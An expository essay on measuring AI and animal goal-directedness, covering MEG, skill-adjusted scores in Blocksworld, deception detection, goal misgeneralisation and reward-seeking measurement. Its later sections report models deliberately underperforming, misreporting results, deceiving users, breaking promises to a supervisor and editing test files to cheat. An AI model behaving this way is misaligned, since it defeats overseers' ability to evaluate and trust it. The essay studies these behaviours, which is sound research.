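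The choice of variables has a larger effect on the score. If the observer lets the goal concern the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. Scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore be uninformative, as MacDermott and colleagues point out. They avoid the problem by leaving actions out of the variables, as in CliffWorld, where goals concern only squares. A system pursuing something the observer never thought to measure may score close to zero, so a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal. They therefore advise treating the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides.

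The score also depends on the situations the system gets into. Suppose two mice each choose between two doors, with twenty runs of the short corridor behind each door. Behind the left door, either mouse would always go to the cheese, and behind the right door, either would wander at random. One mouse takes the left door and scores 20 × 0.69 = 13.9, while the other takes the right door and scores 0. Their policies differ only in this choice, but it determines which habit the observer sees. MacDermott and colleagues accept that two almost identical policies can have arbitrarily different scores for this reason.

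Tom Everitt, one of the researchers who developed MEG, and his colleagues later included it among the measures that fail to separate a system's goal-directedness from its capabilities (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*). This criticism holds for a mouse with a poor sense of smell that finds the cheese six times in ten, which scores only 0.02 even if it is trying as hard as it can. But MEG doesn't simply measure performance either, since the mouse that never gets any cheese has the highest possible score.

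### Testing Rajcic and Søgaard's cases

Rajcic and Søgaard describe a series of cases in which they think MEG gives the wrong result or none. In the first, a mouse may be looking for cheese in a grid that contains no cheese. They argue that every strategy is then optimal, so wandering about is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and any agent counts as directed towards anything it cannot influence.

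The definition doesn't have this consequence. If no policy leads to cheese, all policies have the same expected utility and score 0. Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate this reply and answer that 0 is also the highest score available in such a grid, so it shows only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese, not that the mouse lacks the goal. That is true, but they are equal because the goal predicts none of them better than chance, which hardly suggests that the measure is too permissive.

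MEG can be too strict. A mouse searching for cheese that somebody has taken away, as in Scheffler's problem, scores 0. An observer could avoid this by restoring the cheese on some runs and scoring the mouse on all the runs together. The observer could instead calculate expected utilities from the mouse's beliefs, but would then have to attribute those beliefs as well as the goal.

Their second case replaces the mouse with a stone that can't move. An observer who gives the stone one possible action can gain at most ln 1 = 0. An observer who imagines the stone choosing between left and right also gets 0, because the stone has no influence on the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem about influence may already deal with stones, and they use this case mainly to introduce the next one.

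If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The paper says the verdict depends on what "affecting" the outcome means, since the observer could model the mouse's choices as leading to different states with the same utility. Strictly, the theorem covers only outcomes that don't depend on the system's actions in the causal model, so it may not apply if the model has an arrow from the mouse's move to the outcome. But by the definition, the score for ending up in the black hole is 0 however the model is drawn, because every policy has the same expected utility. An observer who cares about the route can propose a different goal, entering from the left, and a mouse that always does so will score 0.69 for it.

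A more serious objection concerns how finely the observer should specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any piece? If its goal is to obtain cheese, would it be satisfied with cream cheese, cheese it could eat only later, or the legal rights to the cheese? Similarly, a tennis player may want to win the match or to win it by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how anyone can distinguish a goal described by a list of conditions from a goal with one more condition on the list.

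MEG can distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it when the extra condition changes the best action. If the only food in the corridor is mozzarella and the mouse always goes to it, "get cheese" and "get mozzarella" both score 0.69. If there is mozzarella at one end and cheddar at the other, switched at random, and the mouse always goes to the mozzarella, "get mozzarella" still scores 0.69, but "get cheese" drops to 0 because the mouse would get cheese at either end.

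But the observer can only test for cheddar after thinking of it, and each comparison settles only one condition. Nobody can test every condition, and two goals that recommend the same actions in every situation tested will have equal scores. In CliffWorld, a goal that was too narrow even scored higher than the true one. So the objection succeeds against treating the best-scoring goal as a full account of the system's goal. It is weaker against using the best-scoring goal to predict actions in the situations the observer has covered, because the tied goals predict the same actions there.

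### Two mice at once

In the last case, two mice decide simultaneously, and each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. Each decision affects the other, which creates a loop in the diagram. The kind of causal model MEG uses can't contain loops. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that allowing agents to influence each other makes their goal-directedness computationally intractable to model.

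The loop comes from an inconsistency in the example. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, which Rajcic and Søgaard cite, point out that agents who move simultaneously can't observe each other's moves. If each mouse instead reacts to the other's previous move, the first mouse's opening move affects the second's next move, which affects the first's move after that, so the arrows never form a loop. Koller and Milch's diagrams of games contain no loops; these can appear only in a second kind of diagram, which records whose decision rule each agent would need to know to choose well.

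An observer can score one mouse without solving the game between the two. Koller and Milch show that once an agent's decision rule is fixed, its decision can be treated as a chance event. Suppose there is a piece of cheese at each end, and two mice that arrive at the same end share it equally. If the second mouse goes left with probability 0.9, the first mouse gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 pieces on average by going right, and 0.55 by going left. The first mouse now has an ordinary choice between two actions, and if it always goes right, it scores 0.69 for the goal of getting as much cheese as possible.

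The other mouse's behaviour still matters. If it starts going right with probability 0.9, going right becomes the worse choice for the first mouse. A first mouse that keeps going right still scores 0.69, or −0.69 with the optional sign. An observer who didn't notice the second mouse couldn't explain the change in sign.

Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger point when they ask what each mouse knows about the other. Suppose one mouse sees its rival walk away from the cheese. The rival may be bluffing, or it may be bad at picking up the scent, and the right response depends on which. MEG calculates expected utilities from the rival's actual policy, so a mouse that guesses wrong can score badly on a goal it is doing its best to achieve. It is also much harder for an observer to calculate what two mice will do when they reason about each other.

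Modelling agents that reason strategically about one another is sometimes feasible. Koller and Milch imagine landowners along a new road who decide in turn what to build, each seeing only the plots immediately to the north. A tree of every possible sequence of decisions grows exponentially with the number of owners, while their diagram grows only in proportion to it. For some classes of games, this structure greatly reduces the computation needed to find a solution. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the computation such methods require still grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. That limits how far an observer can model strategic reasoning, but it isn't a reason to think the score is undefined whenever two agents interact.

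### Whether the score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard use these cases to argue that a measure such as MEG isn't objective and shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They add that on Dennett's account several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully, so a measure based on that account can't be objective.

Dennett disagreed, as his answer to Nozick showed, and in "True Believers" he called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon". MEG measures how well the intentional stance works. Once the policy, the environment, the variables and the candidate goal are fixed, the score of 0.19 follows by arithmetic, and an observer who gets 0.3 has made a mistake. The fit between a model and a system is also a fact about the system, since a different mouse would fit the same model better or worse.

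Rajcic and Søgaard also write that if people probe for intentional behaviour, they will of course find instances of it. The nearly random agents in CliffWorld are evidence against this, because a search through many possible goals found almost nothing. The warning does apply to an observer who allows goals about the system's own actions, who will then find a perfect agent in any system that behaves without randomness.

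A system's degree of goal-directedness depends on which goal and variables the observer chooses, just as Abel and colleagues argue that agency in general is relative to a frame. The mouse that always turns right scores 0 for goals about cheese and 0.69 for goals about position. Neither number is more correct, and taking the highest score over all possible variables would give every system without randomness the same result. Observers who disagree about the mouse can still state their variables and check each other's figures. A reported score is therefore incomplete without the goal and the variables used.

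The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Rajcic and Søgaard would accept the measures as useful tools if researchers applied them only in suitable settings and stated the assumptions openly, as MacDermott and colleagues do about the choice of variables.

Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to study AI systems in realistic simulations where many agents interact, watching for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms without first defining any goals. Such simulations could reveal dangerous behaviour that no one had thought to describe as a goal, though Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that people may come to use AI agents in ways that today's simulations don't anticipate. But persistence is hard to recognise without some idea of what the agent is trying to do. If an agent tries twenty times to open a locked file, an observer will see persistence only if they suppose that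 the agent wants the file. Otherwise, the attempts will look like a fault in a loop.

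## Separating lack of skill from lack of pursuit

A mouse that finds the cheese six times in ten has the same success rate and MEG score whether it has a poor sense of smell or doesn't always try to reach the cheese. An observer can sometimes tell which from individual moves, as with the chess program that lost most of its games while plainly trying to win. That doesn't work in the short corridor, where both kinds of mouse choose the wrong end equally often, so the observer has to watch them do a different task.

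AI researchers distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its propensity, which is what it tends to choose. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents, but it can be hard to draw in practice. *InnovatorBench* (2025), a test of AI agents on machine learning research, describes an agent that stopped a training run of about 10 hours although it knew it had roughly 21 hours left. The paper classes this as impatience. But the agent was looking for a more efficient way to train the model, so it may have been pursuing a good result and planned badly.

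Lack of skill can also hide the pursuit of a goal. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested whether agents that operate computers pursue a task regardless of whether it is safe or feasible. It scored what the agents set out to do separately from what they completed. Two small models completed the undesirable actions in only 21.1% and 17.7% of cases. The paper attributed these low rates to limited ability, though they could be mistaken for caution. Scoring intentions requires a judge to infer them from an agent's steps, and here the judge was another language model.

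### Adjusting the score for skill

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a system's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They measure the component skills separately, calculate how well a system with those skills would do if it used them fully, and compare this with what the system did:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

Here R is the system's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the average result of a system that makes full use of the same skills. A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its skills, and 0 means it does only as well as chance. A negative score means it does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the observer has misjudged its skills.

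Suppose two mice each get the cheese on 62% of their runs down a corridor (the figures are invented). The floor is slippery, and one time in ten it sends a mouse to the end it didn't choose. The observer tests each mouse's nose outside the corridor by letting it choose between two dishes right in front of it. In the corridor, a mouse that used its nose fully could reach the cheese by smelling correctly and not slipping, or by smelling wrongly and slipping. If its nose is right 65% of the time, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.62.

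| | Mouse with a poor nose | Mouse with a good nose |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the right dish | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Would get the cheese with full use of its nose | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Gets the cheese | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Would get the cheese by moving at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Goal-directedness | 0.12/0.12 = 1 | 0.12/0.36 = 0.33 |

The mouse with the poor nose does as well as it can, while the other achieves a third of the improvement over chance that it is capable of. This difference is compatible with a behavioural definition, because the mice behave differently at the dishes and so have different complete policies.

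The score is unreliable for a system with hardly any skill. If a mouse's nose were right only 52% of the time, making full use of it would raise the mouse's success rate from 50% to 51.6%. An observer who watched 100 runs would typically misjudge the success rate by about five percentage points, which is much more than that difference. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the method could in theory handle cases such as their stone and black hole. But it gives no score in those cases, because full use of the system's skills achieves no more than chance and the formula becomes 0/0.

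### Towers of blocks

Everitt and colleagues applied the definition to language models in Blocksworld, a simulated table with blocks 5 to 10 cm high. A model can measure, pick up and stack the blocks. Each measurement has a random error, typically a tenth of the block's height, and the model is told that it can measure again to improve its estimate.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills measured separately |
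|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Find the two tallest blocks and stack them | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights | All five |

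In the two tasks that involve building equal towers, the environment replaced one action in five with a random one and inserted distracting Wikipedia text one time in five.

A simulation then estimated R*. For information gathering, it took the true heights, added an error to each, drawn from the model's record of estimating heights, and stacked the two blocks that looked tallest. Suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.0 and 7.8 cm high and the errors are −0.1, −0.3 and +0.2. The blocks then look 8.9, 7.7 and 8.0 cm high, so the simulated model stacks the first and third and gets a tower of 16.8 cm instead of 17.0. Choosing two blocks at random would give 16.5 cm on average. In the other tasks, the simulation considered only as many arrangements as the model had thought of, and its mistakes in choosing and building were as large as the model's. The researchers ran the simulation 10,000 times for each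 task and setting.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task. They left out runs that a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, although these could be the runs in which it was least able or least inclined to reach the goal.

Most models did worse than their skills allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their shortfall in information gathering and the combined task was too small to be certain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but built a poor tower without doing so.

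A model looking for the two tallest blocks can take fewer measurements without slacking, because it can ignore blocks that are obviously short. In another run, the same model measured the two blocks most likely to be tallest four times each and the other two once each, and built the best possible tower. Everitt and colleagues reply that most models didn't arrange the blocks optimally, so skipping unneeded measurements can't explain the whole drop.

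The scores also differed from plain success. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they built towers as well within the larger task as they did separately. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was their only task, but they did no better than the other models in the larger task, so their scores were lower.

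One alternative explanation is that models get worse as a conversation grows longer. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps in a single conversation, asking for one thing at a time. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the task themselves, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash in the combined task with four or more blocks. Length therefore wasn't the whole explanation.

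The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This order also largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a fallen tower and how many measurements they took to estimate one height. This suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model, at least within Blocksworld. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in tens of domains before anyone relies on the score outside that setting.

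Those tasks would also have to be harder. According to *GDM paper*, a commentary on the study, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already score over 95% and GPT-4 over 70%. That leaves almost no room to show whether later models are more goal-directed. The commentary describes the score as more promising for detecting when a model that normally tries hard has stopped doing so. But a suitable task must split cleanly into parts from which one can calculate the result, and many difficult tasks don't split that way.

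### Encouraging and discouraging a model

Encouragement can't give a system a skill it lacks, but it might improve the results of a system that is holding back. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at gathering information when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it", and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Both effects were largest with five blocks, but even the encouraged model did worse than its skills allowed.

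In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of prompts on five models and more than 1,300 small tasks. Telling a model that a task was meaningless or that trying was futile reliably reduced its effort and the quality of its answers. Promises, threats and praise had mixed effects. The researchers suggest that some apparent limits on what models can do may come from too little effort. However, effort was judged by another language model, based on the answers. A model that reads "there is no point in trying hard" may also take it as an instruction to try less.

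Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, found that offering five models tips or threatening them before difficult multiple-choice questions had no meaningful overall effect. Scores on individual questions changed unpredictably, rising by up to 36 percentage points or falling by up to 35. With 25 attempts per question, chance alone would produce some large swings.

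The type of task may explain why encouragement helped with blocks and not with these questions. Another measurement nearly always improves an estimate of a block's height, but a model that doesn't know a fact about chemistry may not be able to work it out by trying harder. If a system improves after encouragement, that is good evidence it had been holding back, as long as the prompt didn't also make the task clearer. If it doesn't improve, it may have been at its limit or may have ignored the encouragement.

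### Missing skills and awkward combinations

The method also depends on a complete list of skills. Suppose the mouse with the good nose has a bad memory. At the dishes it can choose at once, but in the corridor it forgets which way the smell came from on two runs in three, and guesses. The best it can do is 1/3 × 0.86 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.62, which is what it does. Its goal-directedness is therefore 1, and the observer who scored it at 0.33 mistook its forgetfulness for a lack of pursuit.

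Knowing how to put the parts together is a skill too. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed open-source models examples of simple tasks and then gave them a task that combined the simple ones. The models often failed to recognise which skills they needed or to assemble them correctly, and the simple examples could make the results worse. Everitt and colleagues read their models' logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to build the towers. But in three of the four tasks, the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

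Even a complete list of a system's skills can mislead if those skills change when the system combines them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, leaving them only to carry it out. Their accuracy at each step still fell as the number of steps grew, and they made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Reasoning before answering reduced this effect. A model that gets a single step right 99% of the time should complete 50 steps without an error 61% of the time. If its accuracy drops to 98% during the long task, it will do so only 36% of the time. With a random baseline near zero, it would then score about 0.6 for goal-directedness, even if it tried equally hard throughout.

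Missing skills and worsening accuracy make a system look less goal-directed than it is. A system can also look more goal-directed than it is, since a longer task may give it time to notice and correct a mistake that the simulation treats as final.

### Whether the system tries during the skill tests

A system that is equally lazy in the skill tests and the full task scores 1, because its weak test results lower the standard for the task. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones. They argue that their results support this assumption, because the models fell further short on the full task than the length of the conversation could explain. This shows that the models tried harder on the small tasks than on the large ones, but they may not have tried their hardest on either.

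In a height estimation task, averaging n measurements of a 7.5 cm block leaves a typical error of 0.75/√n cm, which is 0.75 cm after one measurement and 0.25 cm after nine. Any model that can measure and average could reach almost any accuracy by continuing, so its errors partly reflect when it chose to stop. Everitt and colleagues use those errors to measure skill, and separately use the number of measurements in the same test to measure goal-directedness. A model that stops early therefore has a lower standard to meet in the larger task, so a perfect score there doesn't show full effort, although a shortfall is still informative.

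A system might also fail a skill test deliberately. Psychologists who suspect people of faking memory loss use questions with two possible answers, because someone who knows nothing will get about half of them right. Guessing produces a score of 35 out of 100 or lower only about 0.2% of the time, so somebody who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models that had been told to underperform. The models tended to favour answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the correct ones, so the test didn't expose them.

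Testers can often set how much reasoning a newer model does. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher settings led agents to check their own work more and look up existing answers more often, but didn't reliably improve the results. In one task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest setting reported that its output met a numerical requirement when it didn't, while a low-effort run passed. An observer who measures skills at one setting and the full task at another could therefore get almost any score. Even when both are measured at the same setting, a model that puts in more effort doesn't necessarily make better use of its abilities.

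### When neither beliefs nor goals are known

Everitt and colleagues measure only how fully a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, and either aim could conflict with measuring blocks carefully. If a system treats each measurement of the 7.5 cm block as being as bad as 0.05 cm of error, it should stop after four measurements, or after the first if it treats each one as being as bad as 0.3 cm of error. A low score would then correctly show that the system isn't fully pursuing the assigned goal, even though it is pursuing a mixture of goals as well as it can.

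Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain a deeper problem using what they call the intentional triad of beliefs, desires and actions. Someone who knows two of these can often work out the third. With animals, an observer can usually assume a drive such as feeding or fleeing and infer beliefs from what the animal does. If a hungry dog walks past a bowl of food, it probably hasn't noticed the food. But researchers disagree about which drives language models have, if any, and changing the prompt can change what a model seems to believe, so the observer knows only the actions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explains that even when an observer knows the rewards and can assume competence, behaviour only narrows a system's beliefs to a range.

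Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's language model, that it was Qwen, a different model. When it went on to call itself Qwen, at least three combinations of belief and goal fitted the answer:

| Belief | Goal | Expected answer when told to stop role-playing |
|---|---|---|
| It is Qwen | Tell the truth | Qwen |
| It is Gemini | Play the part it was given | Gemini |
| It is Gemini | Mislead the user | Qwen |

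It was very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. When a prompt gave it a fictional role, such as a secret service agent guarding documents, telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. It also didn't persist in the same way when asked to "pretend" to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. Gemini's persistence is evidence against role-play, but a model that was determined to lie would also keep to its story. They acknowledge that questioning a model is unreliable if it may be sustaining a lie.

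A system's skill is a third unknown. In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the correct answer would help build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think the model probably had conflicting tendencies to refuse and to obey the demand for one letter. But they also consider that it may have intended to deceive the user and failed to hide this, as a larger model would have done. The reply therefore doesn't show whether the model lacked the aim of deceiving the user or only the skill to do it.

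More skill tests could show whether Gemma can keep a secret when asked, though the observer would again have to assume that it was trying. Smith and colleagues see some hope in studying agents that act as well as talk. An agent that denies having access to a file and then opens it gives better evidence of what it believes than one that only contradicts itself in words. But they warn that behaviour in realistic settings often has even more competing explanations.

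## Testing the attribution in changed environments

When two goals predict the same behaviour, an observer can look for a situation where their predictions differ. In the corridor of four cells, a mouse that wants crumbs and a mouse that dislikes going left both go right while the feeder is in cell 4. If the observer moves the feeder to cell 1, the mouse that wants crumbs turns round, and the mouse that dislikes going left stays where it is.

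This test can go wrong in two ways. A mouse that wants crumbs may stay on the right because it hasn't noticed that the crumbs have moved. And if the test goes on for long, a mouse that went right only out of habit may learn a habit of going left. Psychologists had to deal with both problems when they ran tests of this kind on rats.

### Rats that went off their food

A rat trained to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or out of a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines a goal-directed action as one that combines knowledge of what the action leads to with the value of that result. An experimenter can therefore distinguish these explanations by making the food unpleasant to the rat and seeing whether it still presses. This test changes the value of the result, unlike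 the *Discovering Agents* test, which changes what an action leads to.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran two such experiments. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food, and also gave them another food that didn't depend on pressing. In one experiment the rats got the two foods on separate days, and in the other the foods alternated within each session. The experimental group then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and the control group to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the lever had earned sucrose pellets, and the experimenters paired eating them with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats returned to the lever, the experimental group pressed less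 than the control group in both experiments.

The control group matters because illness alone might stop a rat from pressing. Both groups had developed an aversion to a food, and later tests confirmed that the aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed in which food they disliked, so the rats must have connected pressing with the food it used to produce.

Pressing produced no food during the test, because a rat acting only from habit could otherwise have tasted a pellet, disliked it and learned to stop. *Stimulus control of habits* reports on such rats. Those with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as the others while no pellets came, but less once pellets were available again. An experimenter who had supplied pellets throughout would have mistaken their habit for pursuit of the food.

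A rat that keeps pressing after the outcome loses value is harder to interpret than one that stops. It may be pressing out of habit. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a long series of studies found that rats respond to the loss of value after moderate training but not after overtraining. However, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. The devaluation treatment may also have failed, in which case Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers will wrongly classify goal-directed actions as habits.

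The rat may also not yet know that it has gone off the food. In several experiments that Balleine and colleagues review, a single bout of illness after sucrose reduced lever pressing only in rats that had tasted sucrose again before the test. Another researcher found a reduction without this second taste, so Balleine and colleagues tested whether an action's position in a sequence mattered. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for sucrose, or to do these in the opposite order. Half of the rats received an injection that made them ill immediately after tasting sucrose. The other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off sucrose.

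The next day, the rats with the immediate injection performed the action closest to the sucrose less often than the other rats, but performed the earlier action just as often. In a further experiment, a second taste of sucrose reduced the earlier action too. An observer who had measured only the earlier action, in rats that hadn't tasted sucrose again, would have called it a habit. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the two actions depend on different processes, and that a learned association with the food influences the action closest to it. If so, even a drop in responding doesn't always show that the animal is considering the outcome of its action.

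### A coin at the end of the level

Training can leave a similar ambiguity about an AI agent's goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent trying to get the coin would play the same way as one trying to go right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still handled the enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

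In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to use them for something other than the reward it trained on. An agent that had lost its skills would instead die or get stuck. To separate the two failures formally, "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" applies Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to paths through a grid. A policy that always went to where the goal had been during training had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else.

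An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so counting coins alone could have been misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59% of the levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Moving the coin counted against the coin as the goal, but the agent might have been going right or heading for the wall beside which the coin used to lie. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which fits going right but not heading for the wall. However, the agent always started on the left, so it might have been getting as far as possible from the start rather than going right. Starting it at the right-hand end would test which.

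A new environment may also present a choice that the original goal doesn't settle. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then placed it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to get there. This shows that colour influenced the agent more than shape, but it doesn't establish that the agent had wanted yellow things all along, because a goal of reaching yellow lines doesn't determine what the agent would do in a maze that has none.

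Changing the environment can show whether a system pursues something as a means or as an end. In one game, an agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half of them were useless. An agent that wanted only to open chests would have left the surplus keys alone.

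Arghal and colleagues gave their language model a milder version of this test. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key every time. After they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. The model nearly always reached the goal anyway, so the key seems to have been a distraction rather than its aim.

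They also made changes that shouldn't affect a system pursuing the goal. They reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This is evidence against explanations such as a preference for moving right, because a quarter turn would have made that preference useless.

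An observer who knows how a system was trained can guess which goals it might have confused, but not how much variety in training would have prevented the confusion. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went for coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in one corner of a maze, it kept heading for that corner until they had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

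### Setting a model's grader against its users

Developers train many language models with a *grader*, an automated process that scores the models' answers. A model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Both aims lead to the same answers as long as the grader rewards what people want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second aim *reward-seeking*. To measure it, they gave models reason to believe that what the grader rewarded differed from what other parties wanted.

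Højmark and colleagues trained the models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides that described what each party preferred. The documents never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, because the models might have imitated it. Describing the conflict in a prompt would not have been reliable, because a capable model may recognise the prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

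The researchers first taught a model one party's preference at a time, which didn't work. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favoured list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. The model inferred that the leadership would endorse EU law, so it used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that serves its users might adopt the grader's preference because it sees that preference as a clue to what users like.

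The final method avoids this problem by making two parties disagree. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them).

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and close to zero if it uses comprehensions for some other reason.

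Percentage points can understate a change in the rate of a very rare or very common behaviour, so Højmark and colleagues usually compare log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the log-odds increase by 1.65 in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. The model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points in favour of the grader over users. On three other sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader by this measure. They attribute this to training that hadn't fully overcome the model's existing leaning towards the grader. That is plausible,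 but nobody would notice an error of this kind in a model whose goal was unknown.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader's influence on coding style grew over the run, while the balance between users, the leadership and EU law changed much less, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to documents about any party. The increase in the grader's influence was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

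Another experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its work. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks while the leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
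|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These figures show why the method compares two copies with each other. Both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often than the original did before reading any documents, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. If the researchers had compared only the copy in the 40% column with the original, that copy would have seemed to defy the grader. The late version also had a much larger gap between its two copies than the early one on a separate task that tempted it to falsify a report.

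Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it for one model, but only from 2 to 15 for another. The documents never mentioned the models' methods of cheating, so the increases suggest that the models had learned something broader than a particular trick.

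The method shares some weaknesses with the experiments on rats. If there is no gap between the two copies, the model may not care about the grader, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs. Models sometimes failed to recall the documents during tasks, and the researchers revised their training procedure many times to get reliable results. The training could also change more than beliefs. On a behavioural definition, the two copies are different systems from the original, because extra training isn't one of the original's inputs. Conclusions about the original therefore depend on the assumption that the documents didn't change its goals.

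Differences in how convincing the documents were could make one party look more influential than it is. These differences can't easily explain the growth during o3's training, since every version learned from the same documents. A large gap also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it so that developers won't modify it.

### Identifying a reward by experiment

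With enough well-chosen environments, an observer could in theory identify a reward function almost exactly. Amin and Singh (2016) prove this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which distinguishes two sources of ambiguity. *Representational unidentifiability* comes from differences that no behaviour could reveal, such as whether the agent counts its rewards in dollars or cents. *Experimental unidentifiability* remains when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those observed so far. An observer who can choose the environments can remove the experimental kind.

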